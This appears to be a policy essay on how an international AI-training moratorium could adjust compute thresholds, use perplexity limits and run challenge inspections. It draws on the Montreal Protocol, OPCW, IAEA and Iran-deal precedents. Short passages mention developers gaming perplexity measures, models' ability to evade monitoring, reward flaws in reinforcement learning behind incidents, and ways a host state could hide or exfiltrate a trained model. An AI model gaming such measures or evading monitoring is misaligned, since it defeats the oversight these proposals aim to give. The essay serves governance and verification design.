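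The threefold figure may also be too low. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's measure of error had been falling about seven times faster since February than in the years from 2022. OpenAI may also have used larger runs, so the saving in computation is not necessarily seven times greater. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data were small.

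A board could keep up for a short time by cutting the limit by two-thirds every year. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. To give the same assurance, that number would also have to fall by two-thirds every year, reaching a single chip after two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

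This is their main reason for restricting research on algorithms. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to 20 per cent a year, a fixed limit would weaken about sixfold in ten years, instead of 59,000-fold. The board would still have to deal with sudden jumps in efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

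Miotti relies on the yearly review instead of restricting research. He acknowledges in his draft treaty that thresholds are imperfect proxies and that dangerous systems will need less computation over time, partly because people will discover new ways of prompting them. Better prompting also improves existing models, which a limit on training cannot restrict.

### How the Montreal Protocol changes its limits

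The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem in 1987, when nobody knew how fast the ozone layer was thinning or how soon industry could manage without the chemicals responsible. They therefore provided for two kinds of change. An adjustment alters how much of a listed substance the parties may produce and consume, or how heavily the substance counts toward the totals. Other changes, such as adding a substance to the list, require an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

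The secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. An adopted adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

Under the original rule, an adjustment needed support from two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of all parties' consumption of the controlled substances. The largest consumers could therefore act together to block any change. Developing countries used little of these chemicals but expected to use more, so the weighting put them at a disadvantage just as the rules would start to affect them.

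In London in 1990, the parties agreed to replace the weighting with a double majority. An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the votes, but these must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. Roughly 50 of the protocol's 198 parties are developed, so about 25 countries could block a change that everyone else supported. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, though the Multilateral Fund, created at the same meeting, probably attracted them more than the voting rule did.

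The adjustments tightened the limits substantially. The 1987 text required developed countries only to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. In 2007 they advanced the phase-out of the CFCs' main replacements by ten years. They made all these changes by consensus, without a vote. The voting rule may still have helped, because a government that held out knew the others could outvote it.

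Amendments to the Montreal Protocol took longer to enter into force than adjustments. The London meeting adopted one of each in June 1990. The adjustment bound every party from March 1991, but the amendment did not enter into force until August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. The United States did not ratify the protocol's 2016 amendment, which covers a group of greenhouse gases, until 2022.

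An AI treaty could copy the adjustment procedure, but it would have to draw the line between adjustments and amendments in a different place. A chemical company needs years to bring a new refrigerant to market, whereas an AI company can change its training method in weeks. If the board could adjust only the limit on the number of operations, and not the definition of what counts towards it, developers would move their work into whatever the definition left out. The September draft from MIRI avoids this by letting the board change technical definitions and safeguards as well as thresholds.

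Consensus would probably be harder to reach on an AI board than it was in the ozone negotiations, so the voting rule would matter more. The large chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and some of them came to favour a quick phase-out. An AI company has nothing comparable to sell in place of a more capable model.

### The OPCW's slower procedure

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But Novichok agents were not on its lists of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must verify.

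The parties can change these lists without ratification. The director-general evaluates a proposal and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. If the Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change takes effect for all parties. If any party objects, the matter goes to the plenary, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus.

In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, and the Executive Council recommended this in January 2019. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was behind the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury, objected and proposed its own list. In November 2019, the conference of member states adopted the joint proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus. The changes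 took effect in June 2020 and were the first additions to the lists since the convention entered into force in 1997.

The objection rule handles a dissenting state fairly well. Russia could delay the change and add to it, but could not prevent it. The delay was tolerable for chemical weapons because using Novichok was illegal throughout. Delay matters more for an AI threshold, because everything below it is lawful, or at least open to approval, until the board acts. The table shows the effect of each delay if efficiency improves threefold a year.

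| Time until the limit changes | What an unchanged limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit, in operations at the starting efficiency | Comparable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.09 × 10²⁴ | Emergency period in both MIRI drafts |
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | Miotti's annual review, or the usual minimum for a Montreal adjustment |
| 20 months | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | The OPCW's Novichok decision, from proposal to effect |

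### The emergency power in MIRI's drafts

Under the ISIA draft, the director-general can make emergency changes to the training threshold, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research, but only if waiting would pose a security risk. Each change lapses after thirty days unless the board approves it.

Suppose someone publishes a training method that needs a fifth of the usual computation. The director-general could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP the same evening. Under the ISIA draft, the cut would stay in force beyond the thirty days if a majority of the board members voting supported it. Under the coalition draft, it would need approval from both the United States and China, and either could end it within a day by vetoing it.

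The two-power rule also lets either government loosen the moratorium by refusing to lower the limit as methods improve. A government that believed its own researchers were ahead would gain from refusing and would never have to defend a proposal to loosen the moratorium.

The ISIA draft requires a two-thirds vote of the board to grant a special exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but only a simple majority to raise the general threshold. Eight members could therefore raise the limit for every project in the world, while exempting a single cancer project would take ten. This inconsistency is presumably unintended, and requiring two-thirds for any increase would fix it.

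The ISIA draft also does not restrict the emergency power to lowering limits. A director-general might raise one for a month, perhaps because a government wanted a better model to defend its power grid against cyberattacks. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, about 4,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days. If the board refused approval on the last day, the model would already exist. An unnecessary cut of the same length would only delay some research by a month, so the treaty should limit the emergency power to cuts.

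It should also prevent the director-general from issuing the same change again on the thirty-first day, which the ISIA draft does not forbid. The board could dismiss a director-general who kept doing this, but only by a two-thirds majority, so a director-general with the support of six members could keep renewing a limit that the other nine had voted down. A ban on repeating a rejected change without new evidence would prevent this.

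### Should it be easier to tighten than to loosen?

If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, mistakenly raising the threshold would be worse than mistakenly lowering it, so it seems sensible to require more votes to raise it. A board of 15 might need eight votes to lower the threshold and 11 to raise it.

A government deciding whether to join would see that such a rule could leave it stuck with a limit that is too strict. Eight members could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP, which would stop much ordinary university research. Any five members could then block the board from reversing the cut, even if every other member had come to see it as a mistake. This would most worry governments with large AI industries, whose participation the moratorium needs most.

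The board could avoid this problem by distinguishing cuts that keep pace with better training methods from cuts that go further. If training has become three times as efficient, lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP still lets developers build what they could when the treaty was signed. A state that voted against the cut would lose only the efficiency gain, which it had agreed to forgo when it joined, so a simple majority seems enough. Deeper cuts and any increase would change what states agreed to, so both should need 11 votes.

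The treaty could make the first kind of cut automatic. If efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would fall by about 9 per cent each month unless the board voted to suspend the schedule. Deadlock would then leave the moratorium as strict as before, which would help most in a council of two. However, if restrictions on research worked and progress slowed, an automatic schedule would tighten the limit unnecessarily. The board would therefore need a reliable way to measure progress and a duty to correct the schedule frequently.

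American law on the ozone treaty treats tightening and loosening differently. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its domestic timetable whenever the parties to the protocol sped up theirs, and said the stricter rule would apply where American law and the protocol conflict. A tightening adjustment could therefore take effect in the United States without another Senate vote.

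Congress did not agree in advance to everything the parties to the Montreal Protocol might decide. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that their decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges worried about letting an international body make domestic law. The case did not involve adjustments to the protocol's limits, but an AI treaty would raise the same concern. Congress would probably have to pass a statute telling a regulator in advance which of the board's changes to follow and within what bounds.

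Some treaties let a dissenting state exempt itself. A government that objects in time to a new whaling limit is not subject to it, and Norway has hunted whales on that basis for decades. This would not work for a training threshold, because one exempt country with enough chips could build the system that the others had agreed not to build. A state that could not accept a new threshold would have to leave the treaty openly, after a period of notice. States might accept the risk of facing that choice if the board published its reasons for each reduction and let them finish training runs that inspectors had already approved.

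### Would a different measure decay more slowly?

The limits measure how much computation a developer used rather than how capable the resulting model is, and all of these procedures compensate for that. Miotti's draft lets individual states add other criteria, such as performance on tests, but its common limit is still based on computation.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a measure that developers could share. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. For a test text of N tokens, log-perplexity is the average

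L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A lower figure means better prediction. The usual test is on a model that has finished pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and researchers also call the result pretraining loss.

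Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. Cotra and Denain's fitted line falls by about 0.156 a year. At that speed, OpenAI's models would pass through the range in under seven weeks, which could easily happen between two annual meetings.

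Pachocki was writing about promises between companies, and OpenAI does not want a moratorium. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A treaty could still use the measure for a stricter purpose.

A board would need to adjust a limit on perplexity far less often than a limit on operations, because better pretraining methods would not weaken the perplexity limit. A log-perplexity of 0.70 counts the same whether a developer reaches it through a larger run or a better algorithm.

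On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). But he saw three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. The first is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers.

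| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz similarly argues from the same data that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, differed little in pretraining. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's result would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between the two models.

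Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could game the measure by worsening a model's score without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could remain very capable without using the letter Z. If it gave every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, so it would pass under any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones and think it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating.

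The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to depart from human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

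The first and third objections are serious for a company standard but less so for a moratorium, which can also limit the later stages of training. The ISIA draft already sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on any run that trains an existing model further. That limit would become less effective as reinforcement learning became more efficient, so the board would have to adjust it too.

Comparing perplexity across companies is a smaller difficulty. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Inspectors could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily assemble a common test text, and note that Pachocki did not name anyone to judge compliance. A treaty board could fill that role if it kept the test text secret.

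Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its flaws, but they worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods they could not yet use. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in capability, and a thief could use them at any time. A limit on operations has the same problem. If unused methods cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, a state that left the treaty after five years would have a 243-fold advantage over its position at signature. This is another argument for restricting the research itself.

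Perplexity is unsuitable as the main limit because inspectors cannot measure it without the model. By contrast, they can work out how many operations a site could have performed by counting its chips and reading its electricity meters. A government that hid a data centre would be unlikely to hand over the model it had trained there, and even if it did, the training would already be over.

The board could still use perplexity to decide how far to lower a limit on operations. Under both drafts, inspectors would already have access to approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP reaches a certain log-perplexity on the board's test text, and a year later a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP matches it. Pretraining would then be three times as efficient, so the threshold should fall to a third of its previous level. To measure improvements in later stages of training, the board would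 need to test finished models. The research group Epoch AI already combines such test results with data on computation to estimate how much of the progress comes from better software.

The estimate would cover only methods that developers were willing to show. Approved runs under the coalition draft may use only listed techniques, so the figures would not reflect any improvement that a laboratory kept secret. The board should therefore set the threshold somewhat lower than the measurements suggest, but a majority that wanted to do so would have to persuade other states without being able to show them evidence of secret improvements.

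## Who can order an inspection, and who can block one?

Lowering the training threshold achieves little if a government can exceed it at a site inspectors may not enter. Routine inspections cover only the sites a party has declared. To reach a hidden site, inspectors need a challenge inspection or a similar procedure, and existing treaties differ most in what happens if the board does nothing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless the board stops it, whereas most other rules require the board's approval. Boards often fail to act when a powerful member is under suspicion, so this default can matter more than the size of the majority needed for a decision.

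### Stopping an inspection or approving one

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory. The director-general starts preparing at once and gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by deciding, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. That takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them do not vote to stop it. Afterwards, the Council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection and can consider charging it for the inspection.

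The negotiators of the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests argued at length over whether to copy this rule. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, some wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would proceed unless the board stopped it, and others wanted a "green light" system, in which the board would have to approve it. They agreed that an inspection would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 council members within 96 hours. The threshold came out of late bargaining between the United States and China. As at the OPCW, an abstention or absence is in effect a no vote, so 22 members can prevent an inspection.

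Once the inspectors are in the country, the default reverses. They report within 25 days and then continue unless 26 members vote to stop them. The combination is sensible because a government can plausibly call a request malicious before anyone has looked, but less plausibly after inspectors have spent three weeks there and found reasons to continue. It is untested because the treaty is still not in force.

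### North Korea, 1993

At the IAEA, the director-general can ask for a special inspection if the information a state provides is inadequate. The state may refuse access to places it has not declared, unless the Board of Governors decides that access is essential and urgent.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992. In May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon plant that pointed to several operations over about three years. American satellite pictures showed two undeclared sites nearby that seemed to hold waste from plutonium separation. Samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had.

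On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director-general, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. The Board met later that month, looked at the American photographs in closed session, and on 25 February called for access within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions, and reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. It froze the plant under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal postponed the inspection to a later stage, which was never reached.

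The IAEA never got its samples, so the procedure failed to establish the facts, but it worked better at alerting governments. Seven weeks after Blix's request, they had a formal finding to act on, which China voted against but could not block. No state had to make the accusation, because the request came from an official who could cite his inspectors' measurements.

### Iran and the 24-day limit

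The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set deadlines to prevent this kind of open-ended refusal. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work at a site and Iran's explanation did not satisfy it, the agency could request access in writing. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, the deal's Joint Commission had seven more days to say what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it, for a total of 24 days.

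The commission set up by the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Five votes were enough to require Iran to give inspectors access. Iran could vote on its own case, but it could not block access even with Russian and Chinese support. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the four European members would have needed a fifth vote from Russia, China or Iran itself.

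Nobody ever used the procedure. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two Iranian sites under its ordinary rules. It did not get access until August and September, after its Board had passed a resolution.

Supporters of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal argued that being able to delay an inspection for up to 24 days would not help Iran much, because traces of uranium survive cleaning. In 2003 inspectors found enriched particles in a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples. A training run leaves no such residue, and its operators can erase the records in an afternoon, so an AI treaty needs a much shorter limit on delays.

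### Why no state has used the chemical weapons procedure

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the rules strongly favour the accuser. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker (2002) expected politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return to weigh on any request. The US government must tell Congress what it has done to initiate challenge inspections of suspected violators, as the *Condition 10(C) Report* sets out, but it has still not requested one.

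An accuser also risks being wrong, or looking wrong when it is right. An inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, and Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as conclusive as filled shells. A guilty government could then announce that the inspectors had cleared it.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states do not invoke formal challenge inspections against a violator with a great-power patron. That fits Syria, which Russia protected, but states have also avoided the procedure where milder ones were available. In November 2026, some parties asked Sudan for an explanation under Article IX after reports that it had built up a secret stock of chlorine weapons, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). A government has ten days to answer such a request, and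 nobody has to send inspectors. The OPCW also offered Sudan technical help investigating the reports.

Methods milder than a challenge inspection have had some success. According to SIPRI, OPCW investigations proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, without anyone demanding a challenge inspection. But these methods depend largely on the cooperation of the state concerned, and they are better suited to investigating chemical attacks, which leave victims and contaminated soil, than to finding a secret AI training run.

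After almost thirty years of disuse, the first request would also be a diplomatic event in itself, which discourages countries from making it. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged the parties to set a precedent. A 1998 US law makes that harder by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An AI treaty could avoid the problem by having its secretariat inspect a few randomly chosen undeclared buildings in each large country every year, so that a visit would no longer amount to an accusation.

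Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and let unusual patterns in computing data trigger an inspection automatically. Treaties already tend to give contested inspections to institutions. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in arms control agreements and found that institutions run nine of the 13 meant for challenges, but only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. An automatic trigger would work well at declared data centres, which have meters. A hidden data centre would show up only in indirect data such as electricity supply, where false alarms are a serious problem. If a system watched 10,000 large electricity users and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each year, it would trigger 100 pointless inspections a year. A person would still have to choose which alarms to act on, and the director-general seems the best candidate,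 as in 1993.

### The self-veto in the coalition draft

Both of MIRI's drafts require approval before a challenge inspection can go ahead. *Article X* of the If Anyone Builds It draft requires a majority of the 15-member board, while Scher and colleagues require consensus on the council. Under both, the host must open the site within 24 hours of the board or council calling for an inspection, and a party need accept no more than 20 challenge inspections a year on its territory unless that body changes the limit. The board or council can act on a party's request or on the secretariat's analysis, which should spare some states from having to accuse a neighbour.

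The ISIA draft lets an accused member vote on its own inspection. This does little harm, because approval takes eight votes whether all 15 members take part or only the other 14 do. Article X also sets no deadline for the vote, which is a worse omission because six members could delay an inspection indefinitely by boycotting the vote.

In the coalition draft, the same omission lets an accused member block an inspection. Nothing in the articles on the council, inspections or disputes removes that member's vote. If the United States asks to inspect a Chinese site, China can block the inspection by withholding its consent, and the United States can do the same for an American site. Either can also protect a friendly country, as China could for Pakistan or the United States for Israel. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its default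 and dropped the clause that keeps the accuser and the accused out of the decision.

That clause is hard to restore when a council has two members. If both stand aside, nobody is left to decide. If only the accused stands aside, the accuser decides alone, and each power can inspect the other on demand up to 20 times a year. A council of two therefore has few options besides letting each member veto inspections of itself or allowing inspections on demand. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something close to inspections on demand in their 1987 missile treaty. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years without any vote, though only at sites on an agreed list. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but backed away when the Soviet Union seemed ready to accept.

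Scher and colleagues rely on the two powers' independent verification for assurance that the council might not provide. Each power would also promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and intercepts. This fills part of the gap, since a satellite can find a suspicious building and an intelligence service may learn who delivered the chips, but neither reveals what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence gathering may be infeasible inside military facilities, which is where a government would probably put a secret project. They also call challenge inspections "a critical function", which suggests that they don't consider national intelligence sufficient. Japan and India would gain no assurance from this arrangement because they would see neither power's intelligence.

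A better defence of the draft is that the other power could treat a veto as evidence of guilt and respond to it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often innocent governments refuse too. Suppose American analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese site is illegal, and that a guilty government would refuse an inspection 95 per cent of the time. An innocent one might refuse half the time, because the building holds military secrets and the agreement allows it to say no. A refusal would then raise the chance that the site is illegal to only 32 per cent. If refusing breached the agreement, and innocent governments therefore refused only 5 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise the chance to 83 per cent.

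If a country could veto inspections of its own sites, Washington would have to either tolerate a one-in-three chance of a forbidden training run or act against a site that is probably compliant. Inspections are meant to avoid that choice, so independent verification is a useful supplement to them but a poor substitute.

### One suspected data centre under six rules

Suppose the United States concludes that a warehouse in China holds 1,000 undeclared H100 chips and, on the day a training run begins there, asks for an inspection. At full speed, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The table is based on the assumptions that inspectors under the chemical weapons rule reach China a day after the request and that the ISIA board takes a day to vote.

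| Rule | If the board does nothing | Votes | Latest access after the request | The run by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention | Inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 to stop it | 5½ days | Almost half done |
| Test ban treaty | No inspection | 30 of 51 to approve it | Team in the country by day 6 | About half done |
| IAEA special inspection | China may refuse | 18 of 35 to demand access, if all vote | No fixed limit | Probably finished |
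| Iran deal | No ruling on access | 5 of 8 to require it | 24 days | Finished 12 days earlier |
| ISIA draft | No inspection | 8 of 15 to approve it, if all vote | 2 days | One-sixth done |
| Coalition draft | No inspection | 2 of 2 to approve it | Never, if China refuses | Finished |

The ISIA draft is the fastest route to an inspection if enough members vote for one. The United States, Britain and France would need five of the ten elected members to vote with them. China and Russia could prevent the vote if four of the elected members stayed away. Under the chemical weapons rule, China would have 12 hours to find 31 governments willing to stop the inspection, and it would almost certainly fail.

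Most of the five and a half days is spent arguing about the site's boundary. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site and can then dispute the boundary for up to 72 more. An AI treaty could drop most of this time, because a data centre has a fence and a street address.

A short time limit only helps if inspectors can arrive in time. Tucker's workshop used a fictional case in which the OPCW needed to send 30 people to a country whose scheduled flights had 20 free seats a day. According to OPCW (2022), the parties told the OPCW's staff in 2003 and again in 2008 to stay ready for a challenge inspection. An AI inspectorate would need a team on call and probably an aircraft.

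On this comparison, the best starting point for AI is the chemical convention's default, combined with the ISIA draft's 24-hour deadline for access. The cap of 20 inspections would then need to change. If any party could demand an inspection and the cap covered all inspections on a country's territory, China's allies could use up its 20 early each year on harmless sites. Giving each accusing country its own allowance, as the missile treaty did, would prevent that. Twenty inspections are also too few for random searches. If the hidden chips could be in any of 200 buildings, 20 random visits in a year would have only a one-in-ten chance of finding them.

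### What evidence can support a request?

Under the test ban treaty, a request for an inspection must be based on data from the treaty's own sensor network, on technical information from national satellites and similar equipment, or on both. Some negotiators objected to allowing national information because a few rich states collect most of it, but the United States insisted on including it. Testimony from a worker at the site would not be enough on its own.

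That restriction suits nuclear explosions, which shake the ground. It would be a mistake for AI, because someone who worked on a secret training run may be the only source who knows its purpose. Both of MIRI's drafts accept any "credible information about dangerous AI activities". They also bar parties from punishing whistleblowers or their families, void contracts that forbid disclosure, and require other parties to offer asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but warn that governments may see this as paying their citizens to defect.

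The coalition draft would deter the whistleblowers it most depends on, because the United States and China see everything the secretariat receives. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese project through the anonymous channel, the secretariat would have to send the report to Beijing. The secretariat must also protect the engineer's identity, but a detailed report on a project with thirty staff would leave few suspects. Punishing the engineer would be a violation, but the council judges violations by consensus, so China could veto the finding. Article X of the ISIA draft has no such sharing requirement, and the coalition draft should at least exempt whistleblowers' reports from its own.

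Informants can also lie, especially if they hope for asylum. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his account in its case for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted inventing it. A treaty could reasonably require one independent piece of evidence before a whistleblower's claim leads to an inspection. In Tucker's workshop, the fictional accuser cited a doctor's conversation with a factory worker, an intercepted phone call about missing chemicals and infrared images of unusual work at night. For a data centre, the equivalents might be a technician's tip, a shipment of chips that never reached its declared buyer and heat from a supposedly empty building.

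Researchers' activities can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would let the agency interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work. If twenty specialists in large training runs all took vaguely described jobs in the same small town, inspectors would have a reason to look there. The drawback is that thousands of people who have done nothing wrong would live under surveillance.

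An accuser may still hesitate to reveal how it learned of a suspected violation. It could show its evidence to the director-general alone, who would tell the board only whether the evidence was credible. The board would then have to trust one official's judgement, so this works better if inspections proceed by default than if members must be persuaded to approve them.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

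Governments have legitimate reasons for keeping inspectors out. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected one method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concern about proprietary information. A large data centre may hold patients' records, a company's most valuable models and military plans.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, admit only one inspector to a room, or limit the team to a sample of buildings that it chooses at random. The host must also make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not breach the convention. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no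 building is too sensitive for some form of access.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may log off its computers during an inspection to protect sensitive information. This matters little when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but it would ruin an inspection of an AI data centre, where the running programs are the evidence. An AI treaty should instead require the host to keep the chips working and preserve the usage records, which inspectors could check against the electricity meters without reading anyone's files. MIRI's drafts call for inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information but leave the methods to be worked out.

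Inspecting halls at random protects secrets well but can miss a small operation. If a site has 50 halls and the inspectors may choose ten, they have a 69 per cent chance of entering at least one of five halls used for forbidden training. If the training occupies only one hall, which has room for 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 20 per cent. The inspectors should therefore see power and network records for the whole site before choosing halls.

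Inspectors also need to stop the results, such as a trained model, from leaving the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors examine departing vehicles, but not people or private cars. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a memory card. Both of MIRI's drafts sensibly allow searches of people and vehicles during the 24 hours before access. Neither mentions network connections, the easiest way to get a model out, so when the board orders an inspection, it should also require the host to record all network traffic leaving the site. The host would still have a day to wipe its machines, so the treaty should count missing records as a violation in themselves.

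## What can the board do when a party breaks the rules?

The board has to respond when inspectors find a forbidden training run or a government keeps them out. The table lists the possible responses from mildest to harshest, and who controls each one.

| Power | IAEA | OPCW | Montreal Protocol | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Secretariat or Board | Council or any party | Secretariat or ten-party committee | Any party, with an answer due in five days |
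| Declare a breach | Board, by majority | Council or plenary, by two-thirds | Plenary, on the committee's advice | Council, by consensus |
| Give or withhold help | Board | None as a penalty | Plenary and Multilateral Fund | None |
| Suspend a member's rights | Plenary, by two-thirds, if the Board recommends it | Plenary, by two-thirds, if the Council recommends it | Plenary | Not listed |
| Refer the case to the Security Council | Board | Council or plenary | None | Any party may appeal to it |
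| Impose sanctions | None | Plenary may recommend them | Plenary may restrict trade in the chemicals | Council may call for them |
| Use force | None | None | None | Any party, on its own judgement |

Under the existing treaties, a board can take only roughly the first half of the steps on this list by itself. The later steps depend on the Security Council or on governments acting on their own.

### Helping a party to comply

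The parties to the Montreal Protocol assumed that most violators would be willing to comply but unable to. Every party reports its production and trade in the controlled chemicals each year, and the secretariat compares the figures with the limits. If a party has exceeded its limits, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, ten states that the plenary elects for two-year terms. Another party or the violator itself can also raise a case. The committee asks for an explanation, then it and the government work out a plan that sets a ceiling for each year until the country complies again. The plenary approves the plan. A state may not help draft the recommendation on its own case, even if it sits on the committee.

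Developing countries have a financial reason to keep to these plans. The Multilateral Fund pays them in instalments, under agreements that specify how much the Fund will deduct if a country exceeds its ceiling. A government that follows its plan keeps its good standing and its aid. If it doesn't, the plenary can ask exporters to stop supplying it with the chemical in question.

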